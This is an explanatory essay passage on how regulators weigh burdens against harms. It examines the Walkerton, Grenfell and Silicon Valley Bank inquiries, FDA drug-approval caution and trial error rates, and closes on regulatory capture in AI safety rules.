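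Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, responded to the EPA in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They point out that the agency has for decades published ranges alongside its central estimates, and that outside scientific panels repeatedly supported its methods. They also reject the idea that air meeting the national standard is free of risk, since choosing a margin of safety is a policy decision. In 2024 the EPA itself wrote that studies continued to find effects on death rates with no safe threshold. The economists add that cost estimates are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only six lines.

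These economists work on such estimates, so they have a professional stake in the method, but their main argument is convincing. The EPA's objection to national averages is a reason to model each place separately or to publish a wide range. When an analysis gives costs in dollars and benefits only in words, many readers will treat the benefits as zero.

The change's effect on the rules themselves is harder to predict. Resources for the Future notes that the EPA often can't legally base a rule on these estimates, but they are an important part of how it justifies its rules to the public. When the agency tightened its fine-particle standard in 2024, its press release opened with estimates that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. An official defending a similar rule now would not have such figures.

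People outside the government can still estimate the benefits lost when rules are repealed. Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026) that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cost about $780 billion in lost health benefits, on top of the lost climate benefits. That figure doesn't appear in an account of cost savings, and an agency is free to ignore it. It isn't directly comparable with the $1.5 trillion the administration hopes to save in 2026, because the two totals cover different sets of rules.

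### Too urgent to assess

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, normally has to study the economic, social and environmental effects of an important proposal and consult the public for at least twelve weeks. It can skip these steps when a matter is urgent. Campaign groups alleged that the Commission had done so without good reason in three cases, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions.

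One case concerned the first "omnibus", a February 2025 package that reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental harm. The Commission has since proposed other omnibus packages, including one that covers AI. Another case concerned a 2024 proposal, made after large protests, to relax environmental conditions for farmers. The third concerned tougher laws against migrant smuggling, so the Commission also took shortcuts when it was not trying to cut burdens.

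The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes how little time and evidence went into some of the proposals. For the omnibus, the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment, instead of the normal ten working days. The Commission also held meetings with selected groups, most of which represented industry, and couldn't explain how it had chosen them. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration.

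For the farming proposal, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations. Most of the studies it relied on were about farmers' paperwork rather than effects on the environment. It published its supporting evidence more than nine months after the proposal, when the law had been in place for seven months.

The Commission defended these choices by saying that the farm protests had partly turned violent and could have got out of hand, and that farmers knew best where the burdens came from. It had deliberately spoken only to those "directly concerned", and said it already knew roughly what environmental groups thought. In the omnibus case, companies were about to come under the reporting duties it wanted to postpone. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must be able to act quickly, but she wasn't convinced that environmental groups had no direct concern in a law that might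 affect the environment. She did not judge whether the proposals themselves were good.

In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and explain its exceptions, and to publish the evidence for urgent proposals within three months. It also promised to seek views through a call for evidence, a "reality check" or other targeted consultation. A reality check is a meeting where officials ask people who work with a law how it functions in practice. The Commission offered only to "reflect" on clearer criteria for urgency, and the list of criteria it published in April included "political context". It had also told the Ombudsman that its evidence papers would summarise stakeholders' views, but the April document left this out.

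The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the three cases on 23 June. Anjinho found the Commission's reply constructive overall but short on concrete commitments. She said she would monitor how the Commission applied its revised rules. She was also not convinced that a call for evidence was enough, because it comes before people can see which option the Commission prefers.

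Anjinho wrote that it was unclear whether reality checks allow a balanced representation of everyone affected. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that had brought two of the complaints with others, put this more strongly in its press release, *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026), saying the Ombudsman had made clear that reality checks are "structurally imbalanced" in favour of big lobbies. The complainants, not Anjinho, had argued that reality checks usually include only company representatives. Her finding about the meetings of February 2025 supports their concern, but it covers one set of meetings and doesn't show how the Commission runs the others.

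## What did official inquiries find when disaster followed a drive to cut burdens?

Official inquiries have examined at least three disasters that followed government efforts to reduce the burden of regulation: the contamination of drinking water that poisoned people in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, in 2000; the fire that destroyed Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, in 2017; and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in California in 2023. The investigators could read internal letters and question officials, so they learned much more about what regulators knew than counting public comments can show. In all three cases, someone had told the regulator about the danger or its own staff had found it.

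### Walkerton: a test result that stopped at one desk

In May 2000, after days of heavy rain, bacteria from cattle manure got into a well supplying Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002), from the inquiry led by a judge, found several causes. For more than 20 years the town's water operators had skipped most of the daily chlorine checks and written down invented readings. The province's environment ministry had never required continuous monitors at the well, which would have prevented the outbreak, and its inspectors had missed the false records.

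The drive to cut burdens mattered mainly because of its effect on how test results were reported. Until 1996, government laboratories did nearly all the routine testing of town water. Under an Ontario guideline, a laboratory that found unsafe water was supposed to tell the environment ministry. The ministry would then tell the local medical officer of health, who could advise people to boil their water. In 1996, the government laboratories stopped this testing to save money, and most towns turned to private ones. The guideline wasn't legally binding, and nobody made it so. Yet Ontario law already required clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, to report certain diseases to the medical officer within 24 hours.

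Officials had planned to spend two to three years on the change. A new government, elected in June 1995 on a promise to cut red tape, reduced that to two months. It also set up the Red Tape Commission, a committee of legislators who reviewed existing rules and advised the Cabinet on new ones. The commission directed 36 of its 131 recommendations at the environment ministry, twice as many as at any other ministry, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Legislative, Regulatory, and Policy Framework*. Sixty-eight per cent of those who responded to the commission complained that reporting requirements were complicated and created unnecessary paperwork.

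Over the next two years, several people noticed that bad results weren't reaching health officials. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* goes through the warnings one by one:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | A health ministry official surveyed 42 local health units. Only six of the 21 that replied were getting bad results from the environment ministry as the guideline intended. | He presented the figures to colleagues. Nobody repeated the survey after privatisation. |
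| November 1996 | A health inspector reported that a private laboratory had kept three bad results from the ministry. | The health ministry reminded medical officers of the guideline. The environment ministry didn't remind the laboratories. |
| January 1997 | An environment ministry supervisor wrote that private laboratories failed to notify the ministry "in the vast majority of cases". | A ministry lawyer doubted that a new rule was "even a starter". Nobody proposed one. |
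| March 1997 | The ministry office that covered Walkerton checked four laboratories and found that two weren't reporting. | The office did nothing and didn't tell its superiors. |
| July 1997 | A county health unit complained about laboratories in its area. | A local manager wrote to the seven laboratories there, and at least one began to report. |
| August 1997 | The health minister asked the environment minister to change the law or guarantee that medical officers would hear of bad results. | The environment minister replied that the guideline was enough and suggested a committee. |

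The supervisor who wrote in January 1997 had also noticed that the ministry was receiving far fewer reports of bad results since its own laboratories stopped testing. An official who looked only at the number of reports might have concluded that Ontario's water was getting cleaner.

The lawyer, Stella Couban, told the inquiry that a new rule would have gone against the government's wish to regulate less, taken up staff time after deep cuts and placed a new demand on private firms. O'Connor thought she had judged the political climate correctly. But the formal test for new rules weighed benefits against costs, and the commission's stated aims included protecting health and safety. A reporting duty might have passed the test, but no official proposed one.

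The laboratories don't seem to have been the main obstacle to reporting. Some withheld results from the ministry because they thought they owed clients confidentiality, but none of the seven that received the manager's letter objected to it. One of them, Lakefield Research, had debated the issue at length and started reporting once it had the letter. The laboratories' association had been asking for compulsory accreditation since 1992, warning that some laboratories were cutting corners to save money. Complaints about paperwork therefore had an indirect effect. Businesses complained about forms in general, the government turned this into a policy, and officials then gave up on one particular report that could have protected people.

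The health minister's letter drew on a memo from the province's chief medical officer, who called the lack of a legal duty "a serious oversight". The environment minister, Norman Sterling, testified that the issue had not been a high priority for his ministry and that he hadn't read the guideline when he replied. The committee he suggested met once in 1997 and twice in 1998. A draft it considered in 1998 would have had laboratories notify only the waterworks' owner, who would then tell the medical officer.

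That draft would probably have failed in Walkerton. On 17 May 2000, A&L Canada Laboratories, which had taken over the town's testing a few weeks earlier, found gross contamination and told only the waterworks manager, Stan Koebel. Two days later, health officials investigating sick children phoned him, and he said he thought the water was fine. The officials didn't advise people to boil the water until 21 May. The town's previous laboratory had followed the guideline voluntarily, but it had left the business in April because of pressure to cut costs.

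O'Connor concluded that if the law had required A&L to report the result, it would have done so, and health officials would have issued their advice by 19 May. That would have prevented about 300 to 400 illnesses, roughly one in seven, but probably none of the seven deaths. The government introduced the requirement in August 2000, three months after the outbreak.

The Cabinet also approved cuts that removed more than 30 per cent of the environment ministry's staff, despite repeated warnings of a greater risk to health. O'Connor found that the cuts made inspectors less likely to discover the missing monitors or the false records. But the ministry had approved the well without conditions in 1979, and the false records began long before 1995. The drive to cut burdens therefore explains the outbreak's unnecessary size much better than it explains why the outbreak happened.

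### Grenfell: a clearer rule counted as a cost

The Grenfell fire killed 72 people. It spread over the outside of the building through cladding panels of thin aluminium sheets with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In the UK government's progress report *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2* (2026), ministers accept that the disaster was preventable.

Builders in England relied on official guidance, Approved Document B, which accepted a Class 0 fire rating for the panels on a tall building. The tests behind the rating measured things like how fast flames spread across the surface, so a panel with a highly combustible core could pass. In 1999 a committee of MPs urged the government to require a large-scale fire test instead, and said it shouldn't take deaths to bring about a change.

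In 2001 the government paid for a fire test on the type of panel later used at Grenfell. The fire was so severe that the testers stopped the test in under six minutes, according to Inside Housing's *‘Complacent’ government ‘well aware’ of cladding risks before Grenfell fire*. The department responsible for building rules did not publish the result or warn builders. The inquiry concluded that officials had forgotten the test rather than suppressed it. Britain's "one-in, one-out" rule began only in 2011, so it can't explain this failure.

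In 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. The department asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a fire research body, to investigate, then stopped the work within a month. Brian Martin, the official who knew the guidance best, had written 11 days after the fire that he didn't expect the guidance to need changing. The BRE later tested panels from the building for the police, and they burned badly. London's fire commissioner asked the government to have landlords check for similar panels. The department instead wrote to councils to remind them of the existing guidance.

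The inquest jury found in March 2013 that the Lakanal fire would have spread to another flat even if the panels had been Class 0. The coroner then wrote to the minister in charge, Eric Pickles, calling Approved Document B "a most difficult document to use" and recommending clearer guidance on how to stop fire spreading over outside walls. The Grenfell inquiry's final report (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) describes what happened to her advice.

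Officials recommended a review of the whole document and told Pickles that it would disrupt the construction industry. They could have revised only the few pages that concerned the coroner. Martin accepted at the inquiry that someone might have added the point about disruption to please a department committed to deregulation. Pickles promised the coroner a new edition in 2016 or 2017.

In 2015, officials merged the work into a wider review of building rules. They hoped savings in one area would offset any extra requirements in another, as Britain's offsetting rule required. They believed even a clearer version of the same guidance would count as a cost, because builders would have to spend time reading it. The expected date slipped to 2018. A group of MPs concerned with fire safety urged the department more than 14 times to act on the coroner's advice, and Martin wrote in response to one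 letter that "we'll do it when we're ready". When Grenfell burned in June 2017, the department still hadn't published the paper meant to open the discussion.

Pickles, by then Lord Pickles, denied that the deregulation policy had caused any of this. He testified that the policy didn't cover fire safety guidance and that applying it there would have been "ludicrous". He blamed officials for making assumptions about what ministers wanted. Two junior ministers also said they hadn't been aware that officials felt such pressure.

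The inquiry rejected Lord Pickles's account because his own letters contradicted it. He had asked the government's deregulation committees to clear changes to building rules. In May 2013, the month he answered the coroner, he also criticised the Welsh government for requiring sprinklers in new homes. Inside Housing quotes the inquiry's conclusion that enthusiasm for deregulation so dominated the department that it "ignored, delayed or disregarded" matters of life and death. However, no official had asked for a fire safety exemption, so nobody knows whether ministers would have refused one.

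Deregulation was one of several reasons for the delay. The department had too few staff, gave priority to a review of housing standards and then to a housing policy paper, and went through two general elections. Officials briefed new ministers so poorly that one thought the coroner's urgent points had all been dealt with. Martin had commissioned seven research projects for the review, none of them on fire on outside walls, though he later ordered a separate study of that.

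It is also uncertain whether keeping the promise would have saved the tower. Builders had finished the new cladding by mid-2016, so a new edition in 2016 or 2017 would probably have come too late. A narrow revision in 2013 or 2014 might have been early enough to help, but only if it had dealt with Class 0. Neither Martin nor the BRE's witness had told the coroner how badly some Class 0 products burned, although the department and the BRE had known this since the 2001 test.

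The inquiry also found that some manufacturers had deceived the market, and it called their "systematic dishonesty" a very significant reason why Grenfell Tower had such dangerous materials on it. It found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the box-like shape used on the tower. This is a different problem from a complaint asymmetry, which can arise without any lying. A department that gave more weight to safety could still have believed a false claim about a product, but this department had paid for a test that showed the danger.

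### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, from $71 billion to more than $211 billion, mostly because it took in deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose sharply in 2022, while its customers were drawing down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds and needed new capital. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

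The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been the bank's main federal supervisor. Seven weeks later it published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* lists four causes, starting with the failure of the bank's managers and directors. The second and third were that supervisors didn't see how vulnerable the bank was, and that they were too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The fourth was a loosening of rules and supervision after the 2018 law that raised the Dodd-Frank Act's size threshold.

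Supervisors had plenty of information about Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings about its safety and soundness when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Examiners rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. They noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were about to lower its rating for that risk when it collapsed.

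The reviewers partly blamed a change in supervisory policy. From about 2018, senior officials put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and expected examiners to have stronger evidence before they acted. Staff told the reviewers they had felt this pressure, although no formal policy required them to go easier on banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. But Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, told Bloomberg News it was "not true" that supervisory guidance had become weaker, according to Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB*.

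Other critics think the review gave the wrong factors too much weight. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid rate rises instead of the 2018 law. A group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the US deposit insurer, wrote that the bank's managers had broken "basic 'Banking 101' principles" (quoted by the law firm Davis Polk). In the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), a witness argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to focus on core financial risks, not enforce more rules.

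Mismanagement probably explains why Silicon Valley Bank failed when most banks of similar size survived the same rise in interest rates. That doesn't excuse its supervisors, whose job is largely to catch mismanagement. Barr's team conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, though they would probably have made it more resilient. The evidence about pressure on supervisors is also weaker than at Grenfell. It relies heavily on what staff said after a public failure, when they had a reason to blame their former leaders, and Barr was judging his predecessor's policy. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who audits it, concluded more narrowly in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that supervisors hadn't changed their approach as the bank's risks changed.

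In April 2023 the Federal Reserve promised tougher supervision and stricter rules, as Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023) reported. It changed direction in 2025, after Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision. That autumn it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork, and Bowman planned to cut the supervision division's staff by about 30 per cent. This is close to what the critics had recommended. It could help if examiners now act faster on problems such as interest-rate risk, but a smaller staff may have less time to find them.

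### Why the warnings carried so little weight

In these cases, well-informed people did speak up, including doctors, a fire commissioner, a coroner, MPs and the regulators' own examiners. Some of them wrote repeatedly. The regulators still went wrong, so the silence of the people who benefit from a rule was probably not the only cause.

One likely reason for their failure is that officials were held accountable for the burdens their rules imposed, but not for how they handled warnings. In April 2011 the British prime minister told ministers that they were personally accountable for the number of regulations their departments had. The same government's building department had no procedure for recording a coroner's recommendations or tracking what it had done about them. In Ontario, 15 environment ministry staff worked on the review of regulations in 1995 and spent most of their time responding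 to the Red Tape Commission. After privatisation, the ministry had no programme for checking whether private laboratories reported bad results.

Warnings also became weaker as officials passed them on. The coroner asked for clearer guidance on outside walls. Just over two years later, a new minister's introductory briefing included a picture of the Lakanal fire on one slide but apparently no discussion of the coroner's advice. Later requests to publish the research for the review were marked "routine" when they went to ministers. Ministers who read only their officials' papers had little reason to think the matter urgent. But the MPs' fire safety group was telling ministers it was urgent, and the inquiry criticised three of them for failing to engage with the group.

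The lack of public pressure may still have played a part. Nobody in Walkerton knew in 1997 that a missing duty might one day make them ill, so no voter pressed Sterling to reply differently. Ignoring a colleague's letter is less risky for a minister when the public has never heard of the problem. The inquiries didn't test this, but it would explain why both governments acted within months of the deaths.

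### What three disasters can't show

Like the court reports that Rasmussen studied, these inquiries exist only because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often cutting burdens does harm. Suppose 20 governments launch a drive to cut burdens and 20 don't, and two in each group suffer a disaster in the next ten years. Disasters were equally common in both groups, so the drives made no difference. But the inquiries into the two disasters in the first group would still find memos about red tape and officials who didn't dare to propose a rule, and anyone who read only those reports would probably blame deregulation.

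Suppose that four of the 20 burden-cutting governments have a disaster and one of the 20 others does. The difference between 20 and 5 per cent is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because if five disasters fell at random among the 40 governments, at least four would be in the burden-cutting group about 17 per cent of the time. Disasters are so rare that even a complete list of countries might not settle whether cutting burdens makes them more likely.

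Inquiries can also make a warning look clearer than it was. If a ministry gets 50 alarming letters a year and one of them in ten years comes before a disaster, investigators will find that letter and overlook the other 499. Acting on every warning would have drawbacks too. O'Connor refused to blame Walkerton's health officials for taking two days to advise people to boil their water. He cautioned against hindsight and noted that needless alarms are costly and may make people less likely to believe the next one. The failure to act on the letters about Ontario's laboratories is harder to excuse in this way, because people in different offices reported the same specific fault and a check of four laboratories had confirmed it.

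The inquiries can establish how a particular decision came about, and sometimes what a different decision would have changed. O'Connor's estimate of 300 to 400 avoidable illnesses is useful because it separates the effect of the missing duty from everything else that went wrong. Bank supervisors could attempt something similar on a larger scale, without waiting for a collapse, by comparing how much interest-rate risk banks took on just below a size threshold, where the rules were lighter, and just above it.

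The evidence on ordinary inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency used to choose some firms for inspection at random, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. A government that stopped such inspections to reduce the burden on firms should therefore expect more injuries, though the result might not hold for other kinds of inspection.

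Fires that kill 72 people are too rare for that comparison, but researchers can count the failures that come before a disaster, such as unsafe water results that never reach a doctor. In March 1997 a single environmental officer checked four of Ontario's laboratories. Three years before anyone in Walkerton fell ill, the same check across the province, before and after privatisation, would have shown whether the change had made reporting worse.

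## When does the asymmetry run the other way, towards too much regulation?

Officials in Ontario and London had reasons to avoid proposing a rule, but an official who decides whether a new medicine can go on sale has more reason to avoid saying yes than saying no. If she approves a drug that kills people, their doctors can often name the drug and newspapers can name the agency. If she holds back a drug that would have saved people, they die of the disease they already had, and hardly anyone blames her. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market think tank, puts these patients in "an invisible graveyard". Like the 24 bakers whom the mixer rule spared, they can't speak up, because patients seldom know that an unapproved drug would have cured them.

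Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s. Schmidt said that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency hadn't tried to count them, but that it couldn't find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Ralph Nader, however, told senators that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. Both could be right, since companies press for their drugs all year in meetings that few people notice, while Congress criticises approvals in front of cameras.

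### The drug law of 1962

Congress tightened American drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market because she thought the testing was inadequate. Even so, more than 2.5 million experimental tablets had gone to 1,200 American doctors, and women who took them gave birth to ten deformed babies. The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over tests on people and ended a rule that let companies sell a drug if the agency hadn't objected within 60 days.

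Companies introduced 233 new compounds in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the law for the whole drop. He modeled how the number of new drugs followed demand before the law, predicted how many would have appeared without it, and compared that prediction with the actual number.

Peltzman then estimated what consumers had gained and lost. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had been misled into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned that it didn't work. But demand four years after a launch was about the same as at the start. He therefore estimated the annual gain from fewer useless drugs at only about $100 million, compared with losses of $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another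 $50 million from weaker price competition.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that other things had changed too. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, better safety science had made testing more expensive, and the easiest discoveries may have run out. They used Britain for comparison, since it had been through the same changes but didn't require formal proof that a drug works until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They expected this to be an underestimate, because Britain had also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963. But they had only two years of British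 data from before the American law.

Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for the whole fall. Even so, consumers could still have lost more than they gained. If the law caused only a third of the $300–400 million loss, they would still have lost at least $150 million a year in total and gained $100 million.

Peltzman's estimate of the gain is more doubtful. Seidman points out that a doctor can't learn much about a drug from experience without a large controlled trial. If doctors never find out that a drug is useless, demand for it won't fall, and Peltzman's method will count it as valuable. But Peltzman also looked at ratings by hospitals and other experts, which suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

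At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged the economist Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but wouldn't vouch for them. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, later produced a proper list by comparing the two countries drug by drug, and concluded that America had lost more than it gained from its caution. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. According to several of its staff, one official who could block them distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans weren't missing anything.

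One of the two drugs Peltzman had mentioned, practolol, caused serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. So American caution about heart drugs probably led to some patients' deaths but prevented others from losing their sight. Nobody could have given Nelson the names of drugs that companies never developed because testing had become too expensive. People who would have bought a product that was never made are even less likely to complain than patients waiting for one that exists.

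More recent evidence also supports Peltzman. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) reports that after the United States lowered barriers to generic drugs in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. He estimates very large net benefits from the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. He also points out that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones that the FDA doesn't control, so a delay may not protect them from unsafe products.

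### An agency with several audiences

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's behaviour differently. He argues that the agency gained its power by building a reputation with several audiences, which Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* lists as the public, Congress, drug companies and scientists. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that the public believes the agency has kept it safe and generally "gets it right".

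A bad approval can damage that reputation with every audience at once, which would explain the caution. But Carpenter doesn't think the FDA is always too strict. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, he said that industry capture can't explain most of the agency's history, because drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its powers. Overreach can't explain its flexibility over drugs for HIV and cancer either.

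HIV patients show that people harmed by slow drug approval can make themselves heard. They knew their diagnosis and the names of the drugs in trials, and many lived in the same few cities. In October 1988 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access, so delay also threatened the agency's reputation. By contrast, most people who would benefit from a future drug for, say, heart disease don't know in advance that they would.

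*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. Almost any decision will please some audience, so the theory is testable only if someone specifies in advance which audience will matter most.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated whether that figure is right for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in a working paper.

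They start by assuming an even chance that a new drug works. If it doesn't work, they assume that it has harmful side effects. They then look for the trial design with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm = ½ × patients × (harm of side effects × chance that a useless drug passes + harm of the disease × chance that a good drug fails) + harm during the trial

Both kinds of harm are scored from 0 to 1 on a scale that combines deaths and disability. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so wrongly rejecting a drug for that disease does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one. A larger trial makes both mistakes less likely, but it exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and makes everyone else wait longer for a good one.

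| Disease | Harm of the disease | Best number of patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

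The table uses the working paper's figures. The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

The usual 2.5 per cent is stricter than the best standard for 20 of the 25 diseases, and laxer for the other five, which are diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive lung disease. These five account for about three-quarters of the cases. The FEE article calls the study excellent and says in its subtitle that the FDA is "far too conservative". By this method, that is true for most of the diseases, but they account for a minority of the cases.

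The results are sensitive to the assumption that half of new drugs work. If 60 per cent of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective one would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. By the same formulas, it would fall to roughly 17 per cent if only 40 per cent worked. A looser standard could lower the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to try drugs that are unlikely to succeed. The method also leaves out what patients would spend on ineffective drugs, and it gives a mild pill and a toxic chemotherapy the same score for side effects.

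In practice the FDA doesn't treat all diseases alike. It has discretion to accept a greater risk of failure when patients have few other options, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so its decisions may be closer to the ideal than the gap between 2.5 and 27.9 per cent suggests. But the conventional standard is still influential. The statistics blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the first approach in the FDA's guidance on trials that use prior information is to calibrate them to the usual error rate.

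### Alarm, accumulation and rivals

Regulators can also become too strict after a frightening accident. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the finding that people judge a danger's likelihood by how easily they can think of an example. When some people voice alarm, others find the danger more believable, and doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Campaigners and politicians can add to the alarm. One of the paper's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. The alarm there in 1978 led to evacuations and then to a costly national clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein think there was only weak evidence that the waste had harmed residents.

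However, a strong response to one accident isn't always an overreaction. After ten quiet years, the regulator of chemical stores in the earlier example was 70 per cent confident that the yearly risk was 2 per cent rather than 10. If an accident happened in the eleventh year, that confidence should fall to 32 per cent by Bayes' rule, which could well justify a stricter rule. But in an activity with thousands of accidents a year, such as driving, one more on the evening news gives almost no new information about the risk.

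Rules can also pile up without anyone reviewing them as a whole. Seidman describes how Parke-Davis's drug applications grew from 27 pages in 1938 to 430 in 1958 and more than 72,000 in 1968. The applications were for different drugs, and some of the extra pages surely contained useful science. But an official who drops a required test takes the blame if something goes wrong, and gets no thanks from the patients who receive a drug sooner.

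A set of tests can do harm even if each one seems worthwhile. Suppose a drug would earn its maker £10 million before testing costs and be worth another £30 million to patients. The agency considers 12 tests, each of which costs the maker £1 million and prevents £1.5 million of harm. Each test's benefits exceed its costs, but together the tests cost £12 million, so the maker abandons the drug. With nine tests, the maker would have gone ahead. Patients would have suffered £4.5 million of harm that the other three tests could have prevented, but they would still have been far better off than without the drug.

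Some companies want strict rules because the rules hurt their rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), whose title refers to laws in the American South against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers. The railways in Stigler's study acted like the bootleggers when they lobbied for strict limits on trucks. Peltzman's figure of $50 million for weaker competition reflects a similar effect, because expensive tests protect drugs already on sale.

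An agency can't treat an industry's support for a rule as proof that the rule costs little. That support doesn't make the rule bad, though, since a careful baker may want every bakery to have the interlock so that careless ones can't undercut her.

### Who speaks for small AI developers?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies Yandle's theory to artificial intelligence. In its account, the mostly sincere people who worry about AI safety are the Baptists, and the large AI companies are the bootleggers. These companies already have lobbyists and expertise that legislators depend on, while entrepreneurs who haven't yet entered the market have no organisation to represent them. R Street also thinks competition gives the large companies a motive to support regulation, because first place has passed between five or six companies and about ten more are close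 behind.

Suppose a safety audit costs £1 million. A laboratory with £1 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, and could truthfully tell a regulator that the cost is manageable. A start-up with £2 million in revenue would spend half its revenue. If its founder gives up before launching, neither she nor the people who would have used her product will respond to the regulator's consultation. A regulator could exempt small developers, but it would then need another way to find out whether any of them were building something dangerous.

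In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal AI & Society, Metcalf (2025) also warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The paper describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them.

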